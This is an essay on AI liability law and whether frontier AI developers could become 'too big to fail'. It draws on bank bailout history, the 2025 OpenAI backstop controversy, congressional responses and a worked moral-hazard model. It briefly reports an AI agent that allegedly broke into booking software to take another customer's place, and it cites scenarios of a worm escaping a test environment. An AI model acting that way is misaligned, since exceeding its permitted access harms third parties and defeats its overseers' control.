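# Could frontier AI developers become too systemically important to face liability for safety failures?

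## Liability, market discipline and what "too big to fail" means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, several of which work closely with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Together these companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. Debt, supply contracts, share prices and government use link them to the rest of the economy. A company is systemically important if its sudden failure would seriously damage the wider economy or a vital public function. Regulators have so far mostly applied the term to banks. If AI developers are becoming systemically important too, governments, prosecutors, courts or investors might shield them from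 the consequences of a serious safety failure, and a company that expects this might take less care.

Safety failures vary enormously in size. Some harm a single person. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenage boy who killed himself, is suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a man in Australia left it to his AI agent (a model that acts on websites and accounts for its user) to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes larger, hypothetical failures. In one, researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In another, a criminal builds the worm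 with a model that its developer released without decent safeguards.

Mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure are at the top of the range. California's statute on frontier AI defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds bioterrorism and financial meltdowns. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, cites past disasters for scale: the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 tens of billions, and the coronavirus pandemic roughly $16 trillion in the United States alone.

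### Paying for harm

Liability is the legal obligation to compensate people for harm one has caused them. When a victim sues and a court orders the injurer to pay damages, other companies in the same business learn that they could have to pay too. The economic argument for liability is that this expectation gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a test that would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The risk costs $5 million on average, so a developer that expects to pay for its accidents will buy the test. If it expects to escape payment, it can save the $2 million and leave other people to bear the risk.

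Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that the liability system must be justified in large part by the incentive it creates to prevent harm. Ordinary insurance could compensate victims far more cheaply, since several estimates put the legal and other costs of a lawsuit at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. So if a company does not believe it will have to pay, society loses much of the benefit that justifies those costs.

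Courts apply two basic liability rules. Under negligence, the usual rule, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, by a standard the court sets. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of being hit by rubble from someone's dynamite and having a hand bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger.

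In theory both rules produce the same amount of care, because a company will be careful enough if that lets it avoid payment. In practice negligence is harder to apply, because a court has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the company took, and both are difficult to judge with a new technology. In the Raine case the estate alleges that OpenAI rushed its model to market over the objections of safety staff, while OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly before and after release. A company that has met the negligence standard also owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider them when it decides how much of the activity to carry on. For an AI developer, that decision would be how many powerful models to release, and how widely.

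Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI partly for that reason. Ramakrishnan thinks the gap is smaller than it looks, since a court can treat releasing a model with a large remaining risk as careless in itself. Ramakrishnan also worries that developers collect only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so making them pay for all of the harm could keep useful models off the market.

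This is mostly an argument about what the law should become. In the United States, negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a "product". If it does, developers would also be subject to product-liability law, parts of which are stricter. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. In the European Union, a product-liability directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

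A company can face fines and criminal charges as well as damages. A regulator can fine it for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows fines for failing to disclose certain AI interactions. In egregious cases, prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Who controls the case matters most to a company that hopes to escape these penalties. Officials decide whether to seek a fine or bring a charge, and they can settle or do nothing. But the victim controls a private suit, and a prosecutor cannot simply drop it.

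But private suits have weaknesses too. The victim must show that the developer's conduct caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The vast majority of viable claims also settle before judgment.

### Market discipline and moral hazard

Market discipline can make risk expensive for a company without a court's involvement, because lenders, investors, insurers and customers charge more, or leave, when the company takes more risk. Car loans put the same kind of pressure on individual borrowers. According to Experian's *Auto Loan Rates and Financing for 2026* (2026), American borrowers with the best credit scores paid an average of 4.41% on a new-car loan in the second quarter of 2026, while those with the worst scores paid 16.11%. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more because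 they expect to lose more on them, which gives borrowers who want a cheaper loan a reason to keep up with payments.

The pressure lasts only as long as the people applying it have something to lose. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, if an insurer cannot see how careful its customers are, full cover would leave them little reason to take care, so policies typically leave part of the loss with the customer. Expected government help can have the same effect on a company's lenders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015), creditors who believe that the government will protect them have less incentive to monitor a company, and in theory they lend to it too cheaply. Estimates differ on how much banks have actually saved in this way.

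Lenders want to be repaid and have no direct interest in whether an AI model hurts a stranger. They start to care when a lawsuit could leave the developer unable to repay them, so market discipline over safety depends heavily on liability. If lenders came to think that courts or legislators would protect a developer from large claims, they would have much less reason to ask about its safety testing, even if they were sure that no government would bail it out.

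### Where the phrase comes from

Regulators rescued banks they considered too big to fail before the phrase was well known. They bailed out the $1.2 billion Bank of the Commonwealth in 1972 partly for this reason, according to the Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* (2017). The trouble at Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and the country's seventh largest, later popularized the phrase.

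Continental had grown very fast in the late 1970s by lending to companies, many of them in oil and gas. It had also bought about $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank whose lending turned out to be reckless. Stock analysts admired Continental, and as late as March 1982 one rating agency still gave it the top grade. Market discipline came rather late, when Penn Square failed that July. Lenders became alarmed, and Continental had to pay substantially higher rates to borrow, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*.

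In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy set off a run on Continental Illinois, which lost about 30% of its funding in ten days. Deposit insurance covered only about 15% of what the bank owed, and at least 180 other banks had substantial sums at stake in it, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. The FDIC guaranteed all of the bank's creditors, far beyond the normal limit of $100,000 per depositor, and later took 80% of the parent company. At later congressional hearings, the Comptroller of the Currency, a senior bank regulator, admitted that there was then no way to manage the failure of the nation's largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that America had "a new kind of bank", one "called too big to fail".

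The FDIC considers the term "too big to fail" inaccurate and would have preferred "too big to liquidate". When Continental was rescued, its shareholders lost nearly everything and its top managers and directors lost their posts, but its creditors lost nothing. In later rescues, creditors were also generally protected, while shareholders often bore some of the loss and managers sometimes kept their jobs. Calling a company too big to fail therefore doesn't specify whom the government would protect.

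In September 2008 the United States government treated two large, failing financial companies in opposite ways within two days. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15 after officials failed over a weekend to arrange a private solution. Weinberg's *Support for Specific Institutions* describes how, the next afternoon, a prominent money market fund announced that losses on Lehman's debt prevented it from paying back the usual dollar per share. Investors had treated such funds as almost as safe as cash. They rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds, and the Treasury eventually guaranteed them.

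AIG, an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, got help on the day of that announcement. It had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage-related debt and could not provide the collateral they demanded. The Federal Reserve's *Support for specific institutions* records an $85 billion line of credit, and the Treasury received 79.9% of the company in return.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, no written rule specified which companies the government would rescue. This vagueness was deliberate, on the theory that creditors who could not count on a rescue would be careful. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told the commission investigating the crisis that a firm promise of no rescues would not work either. According to Courthouse News, he testified that few governments will accept devastating economic costs when a rescue costs less, and that even if one administration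 held out, markets would expect another to give in.

### Rescue, shield and leniency

Continental, Lehman and AIG all got into trouble over loans and financial contracts, and the people they owed were depositors, lenders and trading partners. A safety failure brings different claimants, such as a bereaved family or the owners of a million damaged computers, and it can happen to a company with plenty of cash. Such a company might avoid the cost in three ways. A financial rescue is public money, loans or guarantees that keep a company going when it would otherwise fail. A liability shield is a law, contract or official decision that stops or limits claims against a company for harm it caused. Leniency means that officials choose not to press a case they could bring, or settle it for little.

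For victims, a rescue and a liability shield have nearly opposite effects. Someone who has won damages is a creditor, and if the company goes bankrupt, that person must compete with other creditors for what is left. A guarantee like Continental's, which covered all general creditors, would presumably have paid the victim in full. A shield leaves the victim with less, or nothing, from a company that may be able to pay. Whether a rescue also protects the company's owners and managers depends on its terms. Owners who lose their shares have lost a good deal. Managers are a harder case because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, those who are not personally liable for the losses may prefer the gamble even if they expect to lose their jobs.

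A company can be protected from liability even if it has no prospect of a bailout. Some American courts have protected gun makers from claims over the foreseeable misuse of guns, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or hard to administer. Those reasons don't depend on gun makers' importance to the economy. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. An AI developer could benefit from that reasoning after a catastrophe, whether or not anyone thought the developer systemically important.

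Regulators can be lenient with an important company long before any bailout. In 1982, according to an account that the FDIC cites, Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. They refused. William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC, remembered them saying that the changes would be the end of the bank and that the regulators would get the blame. The regulators did not force the changes. The Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that this was because the managers had seemed capable and had a plan to fix the problems, so fear of the bank's size may not have been the whole reason. But if Isaac's memory is right, the bank's importance was already protecting its managers two years before the government rescued it.

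A developer could run out of money because its revenue never caught up with its spending, even if its models had hurt nobody, and the government might step in to protect its lenders and suppliers. Such a rescue would be poor evidence that courts would excuse the same company for a fatal accident. A safety failure becomes a financial failure too when the harm is so large that the damages would bankrupt the company. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay everything it owes, and the damages it cannot pay give it no incentive to be careful. Trout expects that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investor confidence, would leave AI companies judgment-proof. Officials would then have to decide at the same time whether to rescue the company and whether to let the victims' claims against it stand.

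## The opposing views on whether AI developers are too important to fail

The possibility of a bailout for AI companies became a public argument in November 2025, largely because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, used the word "backstop". On November 5 she told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments would help finance its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*, Friar spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether that meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly."

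Friar also said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company take on more debt for each dollar of its own, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of chips. Lenders might offer $6 billion at 9% interest, which costs $540 million a year. If the government promised to cover their losses, taxpayers would bear the risk, and the lenders might offer $8 billion at 5%, which costs $400 million a year. The developer would borrow a third more, pay less interest and put up half as much of its investors' money.

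Friar withdrew the word the same day, writing on LinkedIn that it had "muddied the point" that government and industry must both play their part in building industrial capacity. On November 6 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a post on X, quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." Altman made an exception for American chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". A day later unnamed officials confirmed that the administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

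A remark by Altman had made matters worse. In a podcast interview released the day Friar spoke, he predicted that, given AI's likely economic impact, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". Journalists reported the two remarks together, and many readers took them for one request. But Altman had recorded the interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), on October 17, almost three weeks earlier. In his November 6 post, Altman explained that the host, the economist Tyler Cowen, had asked about the dangers of AI and compared it to nuclear power, and that they were discussing a catastrophe such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not how to pay for data centres. He added that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

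Friar was talking about who bears the loss if a developer cannot repay its lenders, while Altman was talking about who pays when AI causes more damage than any company could cover. Altman rejected a guarantee for OpenAI's data centres but did not take back the prediction that the government would cover the damage from a large enough catastrophe. That prediction matters more for safety than Friar's backstop, because if taxpayers pay for the harm and never recover the money, the developer has escaped part of the cost of its failure, even if its lenders receive no public money.

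### The case that protection is growing

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. In a November 18 letter to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, she pointed out that OpenAI had been making written requests for government help for months (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In March 2025 it had urged the White House to use tax credits and loans to support companies building AI infrastructure. On October 27, nine days before Friar spoke, it had asked officials to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It had also proposed grants and loan guarantees.

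Warren accepted that such tools can help critical industries, but objected to an arrangement in which taxpayers take the risk while executives and investors keep the gains. Warren suspected that OpenAI might be following a "deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the wider economy until the government had no choice but to step in.

There is little evidence that OpenAI was trying to become too big to fail. It made its requests openly, most companies would welcome a tax credit, and Altman had denied having that aim. But Warren's worry doesn't really depend on intent. If enough lenders, suppliers and public agencies would suffer from a developer's collapse, officials would face the same pressure whether or not the company had planned it.

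A second letter, sent to Altman in January, addressed the denials (Warren, 2026). Warren noted that Altman had turned down a guarantee for OpenAI but had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the whole AI industry. OpenAI would gain a great deal from those because of its enormous spending commitments. Warren also pointed out that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. Little of that debt appears on OpenAI's own balance sheet, so a government that refused to rescue OpenAI could still come under pressure to rescue its partners. Warren added that Sacks had not yet answered the November letter.

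Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further in a Wall Street Journal article of November 12, 2025, headlined "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business". Warren's letters cite the article. If they are right, anyone watching only for a weekend rescue like those of 2008 will miss earlier forms of support. A tax credit or a cheap loan can move some of a developer's risk to taxpayers years before any crisis, without anyone calling it a bailout. However, such support is not the same as protection from liability. A developer whose data centre cost less because of a tax credit can still lose a lawsuit like any other company, and may have more money to pay damages.

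The law professor Kevin Frazier compared AI developers with banks in *Is AI too big to fail?*, published in The Fulcrum. Frazier gives two examples of risky companies leaving everyone else to pay. The main one is an unnamed bank whose story fits that of Continental Illinois, and the second is the 2008 financial crisis.

Unlike most people who make this comparison, Frazier applies it to faulty technology as well as financial trouble. Frazier writes that large companies and public services are adopting the latest models without knowing whether they will work as intended. If a developer got into financial trouble, or one of its models turned out to have serious flaws, Frazier argues, the public would probably have to save the risk-takers. But Frazier does not show how a flawed model would lead to a rescue. Continental's failure threatened other banks because they had money in it, whereas a hospital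 that depends on a flawed model needs a working replacement. Keeping the developer in business is only one way to get one.

Other critics mainly fear a financial crash. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer warns that the AI boom increasingly resembles a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for rescue. In November 2026, Senator Adam Schiff of California made a similar case in a Wall Street Journal article headlined "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail". Announcing the article, Schiff (2026) called on Congress to make clear that there would be no taxpayer-funded bailout. According to *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail* (Schiff, 2026), some $1 trillion had gone into AI in the past year, and a financial crisis could follow if technology companies could not pay back their investors.

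The claim that no company is too big to fail is in some tension with the warning that the industry's failure could cause a financial crisis, because a company's lobbyists would use that warning to ask for a rescue. Schiff's answer is to have Congress rule out a rescue in advance, but Bernanke's testimony on the 2008 crisis gives a reason to doubt that lenders would believe that commitment.

Schiff (2026) also addressed safety in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, warning in September that developers were losing control of AI agents and proposing that the law require independent monitors inside AI companies. Such monitors might catch a dangerous model before its release. A ban on bailouts would do that only indirectly, by making lenders and shareholders worry more about what an accident could cost them.

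### The case that no rescue is coming

Sacks justified his promise by saying that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models. He added, "If one fails, others will take its place." On this view, the country may well need frontier AI, but it doesn't need any particular developer. A business that relied on one company's model could move to another's, and the government would have no reason to pay to keep the first company in business.

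In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, goes further and rejects any parallel between technology companies and banks. Albergotti argues that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and even useful, because a technology company is essentially a group of talented people who take their skills elsewhere when it fails. OpenAI came close to this in 2023, when almost all of its employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after its board dismissed Altman.

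The example shows that skills can move to another employer within days, but contracts and debts are harder to move. If OpenAI's staff all left for Microsoft tomorrow, the companies that had borrowed to build OpenAI's data centres would still have to repay their lenders, and Microsoft would have no obligation to help. Albergotti therefore answers the fear that the country would lose its ability to build AI, but largely doesn't address Warren's fear about the debts.

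Albergotti also includes the opposing view of the technology journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks a government backstop "is not as insane as it sounds". AI infrastructure is expensive, takes years to build and may never pay off. Hashim reasons that if officials believe the country must beat China to advanced AI at any price, public funding naturally follows.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and broadly favours government help for the industry, makes the most detailed case against a rescue in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. He argues that governments rescue companies for their political importance rather than their market value. That importance usually comes from jobs or strategic value. The carmakers the US government saved in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a state both parties wanted to win. Lockheed, saved in 1971, was critical to military production. OpenAI employs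 comparatively few people, mostly in California, where presidential elections are rarely close.

OpenAI has a better claim to strategic value, but Leicht expects a crash to weaken that claim. People believe AI is strategically valuable because they expect it to keep improving and spreading. If a developer went bankrupt because too few customers would pay for its product, voters might reasonably ask why something so important had missed its revenue targets.

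Leicht's second reason is that much of what the industry has bought, or promised to buy, would survive a crash. Many of the data centres and chips are still only orders, which a failed company would never complete. Other businesses could use the existing computers, though at a lower price. An abandoned car factory, by contrast, is expensive to convert to other uses. Investors in AI would lose a lot of money, but the country would keep most of the useful equipment. Leicht seems right about the equipment, but a data centre that sells for half its cost may still leave a bank or a pension fund that lent money for it with a large loss.

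The third reason is that the public dislikes AI companies and would dislike bailing them out even more. Politicians have since given Leicht some support. On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution against bailouts. Eleven other Democrats joined them, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Under the resolution, the House would oppose any rescue of insolvent AI firms, including emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, and any shielding of senior executives from accountability for reckless conduct that helped bring their firms down (Casar, 2026). The firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy.

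Days later, Democrats won control of the House, and Waters is likely to chair its Financial Services Committee, according to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026). Schiff then planned a companion effort in the Senate, the first there (*Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution*, Political Wire, 2026). The idea also has support on the right, where Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to take it up in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, a column for the conservative site Townhall.

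*An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Barack Obama's presidency suffered from the impression that it had rescued the bankers after the 2008 financial crisis and punished none of them. It also argues that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI companies. Politicians who expect to gain votes by refusing a bailout are more likely to refuse one, at least until they see the consequences.

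However, the House resolution is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), and a Congress that passed it could vote for a rescue a year later. It also concerns companies that face insolvency because of turmoil in the AI market. If a developer with $50 billion in the bank had a model that helped someone poison a city's water, the developer would not need a rescue. The resolution would not stop officials from settling with it for a small sum or legislators from limiting what the victims could claim.

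### The value of seeming too big to fail

Leicht doubts that OpenAI has ever mainly wanted a bailout, because a company that needed one might never regain the trust of the public and its investors. But Leicht argues that a company can gain a lot if people merely believe the government would not let it fail.

A foreign government or large investor worried about a bubble will sign a deal with an AI developer more readily if it thinks Washington stands behind the company. This doesn't require a written promise, or even a request for one from the developer. Before 2008, bank regulators hoped that their silence about rescues would make lenders careful. According to Leicht, silence can instead help a company, because lenders who already assume that the government will help can take that silence as agreement.

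The other advantage is political. AI developers depend on favourable treatment from the government, including permits, access to electricity and rules that let them train on other people's data. Without such help, Leicht writes, America's legal institutions would "bury developers in litigation". A developer whose troubles could bring down the stock market can tell officials that withdrawing their support would be dangerous. It might use the same argument to seek relief from lawsuits, and could then avoid much of the cost of a safety failure without a bailout.

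Leicht considers help for the whole industry necessary, but objects to lobbying when one company seeks special treatment for itself. Leicht does not measure how much cheaper the impression made OpenAI's deals, or give an example of an official who gave way because of it. The argument is plausible but unproven, because it rests on what each side stands to gain.

In Leicht's view, Friar's remark damaged OpenAI because it drew a public refusal from the White House and led critics to treat even unrelated OpenAI proposals as requests for a bailout. Leicht doubts that the remark was a clever test of opinion, because OpenAI had more to gain from leaving the question open.

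Yet OpenAI's problem may not last. Leicht sees three things that sustain the impression, none of which depends on what executives say in interviews. The stock market has come to rely on enthusiasm for AI. OpenAI has signed deals with companies and governments that would suffer if it collapsed. And officials increasingly treat AI as a strategic resource. Leicht partly disagrees with Sacks on this last point. A government may need AI without needing OpenAI in particular, but OpenAI has become almost synonymous with the industry, and Leicht finds it difficult to see how it could fail without taking others down too. The other four developers could replace OpenAI only if its troubles did not spread to them.

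### What a disaster would change

Most of this debate is about a market crash, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) directly addresses what would happen after a catastrophe. Its concern is charity hazard, the moral hazard that comes from expecting government help after a disaster. Trout thinks this would affect AI developers only if the possible catastrophes are large enough to force an emergency response and people see the industry as so important to the economy or to national security that the government would prop it up afterwards.

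Trout considers the first condition met, at least until researchers can rule out more of the dangers that experts describe, such as AI agents that disable critical infrastructure. The second looks increasingly likely to hold, since administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital. Even without a bailout, a developer passes some of its costs to taxpayers if the government uses public money to contain the damage or support the victims. Favourable loans or contracts to help the industry recover would do the same. Altman's insurer of last resort could take any of these forms.

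But a disaster could also turn the public and regulators against the industry. Trout gives the example of nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry faced a backlash that badly hurt its profits and slowed its growth. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout argues that a backlash and a bailout are to some extent mutually exclusive, so the more likely an AI accident is to provoke a backlash, the less likely a bailout is.

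A government can punish a company's owners and protect its creditors at the same time, as the FDIC did with Continental Illinois. Officials would also have to stop a spreading computer worm within hours, whatever the public thought of the developer responsible, while the backlash might take months to produce new rules. The developer would then escape the cost of the emergency unless the government charged it for the response.

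Trout points out that AI developers share a reputation, so the backlash against one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. A developer that skipped a test to save money would keep all the savings, while its competitors would suffer much of the backlash if something went wrong. Liability gives the developer a stronger reason to run the test, because the company that caused the harm pays the damages. Even if fear of another Three Mile Island made a bailout less likely, it could still be a poor replacement for liability.

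Trout's argument about shared reputation also weakens Sacks's argument about replacements. A healthy competitor can take over a developer's customers if the developer fails because its managers borrowed too much. But if its model caused a disaster, the public may distrust every similar model, including the competitor's. The government might then have to choose between supporting the industry and doing without it for a while.

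Leicht's first reason also looks different after a disaster. While a crash would suggest that AI was less valuable than its backers had claimed, a successful AI-assisted attack on the power grid would suggest that it was dangerously powerful, and officials might conclude that they must not let foreign rivals get ahead in it. The public would be angrier than after a crash, but the strategic argument for keeping the developer in business might also be stronger. Three Mile Island is an imperfect guide here because few people in 1979 thought that building power stations more slowly would give another country a military advantage.

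### Where the two sides part

Sacks and Warren disagree about how much depends on one company partly because they have different losses in mind. Sacks is thinking of the models, which customers can replace, perhaps with some trouble, while Warren is thinking of the debts and contracts, which a competitor has no duty to honour. Both could be right, in which case the government would let a developer's products disappear but would feel pressure to protect the people who had financed the company. Whether a developer is too important to fail depends on who has lent to whom, how quickly customers could switch, and whether several developers would fail together.

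They also disagree about whether the hope of a bailout would change how a developer behaves. Warren expects executives to gamble if taxpayers will cover their losses. Leicht thinks a bailout would leave OpenAI badly damaged, so its managers would have good reason to avoid needing one. Even if Warren is right about borrowing, a company that borrows recklessly does not necessarily test its models carelessly. Decades of research on banks can help assess whether the hope of a bailout encourages financial risk-taking, but any claim about its effect on safety needs a separate argument.

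Sacks has promised that officials will not pay for an AI bailout, but Bernanke's testimony suggests that they break such promises under pressure. However, Continental, Lockheed and the carmakers needed help because they were running out of money. Their rescues don't show whether a prosecutor will drop charges against an important company that has caused harm, or whether a judge will reduce what it owes to the people it has injured. Prosecutors and judges answer to different laws than the officials who run a rescue, and often never meet them.

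West and Kak suggest that the protection may already have begun. A politician can sincerely oppose every bailout and still vote to limit developers' liability, perhaps believing that lawsuits would slow down a useful technology. Illinois legislators have considered a bill on that subject, and the federal government has bought shares in technology companies, which gives it a financial interest in their success. Neither limiting liability nor buying shares would break Sacks's promise.

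## How an expected rescue changes the incentive to be careful

Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so the accident costs them no more than one that does $30,000 of damage. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses this example to explain why liability may not make people careful enough. Its mathematical model applies equally to companies. The model leaves out government rescues, but they are easy to add.

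### The model

Suppose an AI developer spends x on care, such as safety tests, security, and work on the problems that the tests reveal. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm worth H. Society bears the cost of both the care and the accidents, so the best x is the one that minimizes x + p(x)H.

The company considers only its own costs, and the judgment-proof problem is that these can't exceed the value of its assets. If it owns assets worth A, an accident that causes harm H can cost it only the smaller of the two amounts, min(H, A).

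Two more numbers bring in the courts and the government. Let c be the chance that the company has to pay at all. It may be well below 1, because victims may be unable to prove what harmed them, officials may be lenient, or legislators may have passed a liability shield. Let r be the chance that a rescue spares the owners their loss. On average, an accident then costs the owners

L = c(1 − r) × min(H, A)

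and the company chooses the x that makes x + p(x)L as small as possible. The smaller L is, the less it spends.

A liability shield and a rescue therefore have the same effect on care, even though they affect victims very differently. If a developer has a 50% chance of escaping liability and, if held liable, a 50% chance of being rescued, its owners expect to bear only a quarter of the loss.

### A worked example

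The numbers in this example are invented. An accident would cause $1 trillion of harm, and the company owns $200 billion and is certain to be liable (c = 1). If it takes no care, the chance of an accident is 5%. Each extra $1 billion spent on care removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so p = 5% × e^(−x), where x is spending on care in billions of dollars.

| | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Average harm |
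|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $3.9 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Company expects no rescue | $2.3 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion |
| Company expects a 50% chance of rescue | $1.6 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| Company expects a 90% chance of rescue | nothing | 5% | $50 billion |

The company stops spending on care when another dollar would save its owners less than a dollar. With a 90% chance of rescue, an accident costs the owners only $20 billion on average. Even the first dollar of care then saves them no more than a dollar, so the company spends nothing on it.

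How much an expected rescue affects a company's incentive to be careful depends on how much precautions reduce the danger. If a few cheap tests removed almost all of the danger, even a company that expected a rescue would probably run them.

Limited assets can also lead a company to do things it should not do at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, a developer with a 90% chance of rescue would release a model that earned it $2 billion, because the accident risk costs its owners only $1 billion on average, even though it costs society $50 billion.

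The example assumes strict liability. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that meets the court's standard owes nothing. Suppose the court requires the $3.9 billion of care that is best for society. The company with $200 billion would still ignore the standard, since spending $2.3 billion on care and risking its assets costs it only $3.3 billion on average. But a company with more than about $368 billion would comply, even though it could not pay for all $1 trillion of harm.

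Under negligence, a small chance of rescue can therefore greatly reduce how careful a company is. A company with $400 billion would meet the standard of care if it expected no rescue. With a 10% chance of rescue, it would do better to ignore the standard, and the risk of an accident would rise from 0.1% to nearly 0.3%. This assumes that the court can tell how much care the company took.

### Whom the rescue saves

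In the model, r covers only what a rescue saves for the owners. If a developer's owners were certain of a rescue on AIG's terms, they would keep about a fifth of their money. The company in the example would then spend $2.1 billion on care, only slightly less than if it expected no rescue. Continental Illinois' shareholders lost nearly everything in its rescue, so the prospect of a similar one should hardly reassure owners.

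An expected rescue could still make the company less careful by reassuring its lenders. Suppose lenders had provided $80 billion of the company's $200 billion. The owners could lose only $120 billion, but the lenders would have reason to ask about safety and to charge more interest if they disliked the answers. If the government guaranteed the loans, the lenders would stop asking. The company would then act as if only $120 billion were at stake, spend $1.8 billion on care and leave a 0.8% risk of an accident, even though an accident would cost its owners everything they had invested.

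A guarantee would remove little useful pressure on developers if lenders are bad at judging AI safety, because a lender who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same rate. Shavell makes a similar point about insurers, who can easily check whether a customer has installed a safety device but may struggle to tell how well it trains its staff.

Charity hazard can arise even if taxpayers rescue neither a developer's owners nor its lenders, because taxpayers may still pay for emergency services and relief for victims. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold such help after a major disaster. In later work, Trout adds that governments often fail to charge for this help in advance.

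In the model, free emergency help weakens the incentive to be careful most when the company could have paid for the accident itself. Suppose the harm is $150 billion and the company owns $200 billion. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would take the right amount of care and leave a risk of about 0.7%. If the government covered $100 billion and never billed the company, the company would accept a 2% risk. But if the harm were $1 trillion, the same help would not change how careful the company was, because it would still owe far more than it had.

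Governments do sometimes charge companies for emergency help. The companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill relied on the government's emergency services, but Trout looked briefly at the case and found that the government provided quite limited help for free.

### Future profits and the race

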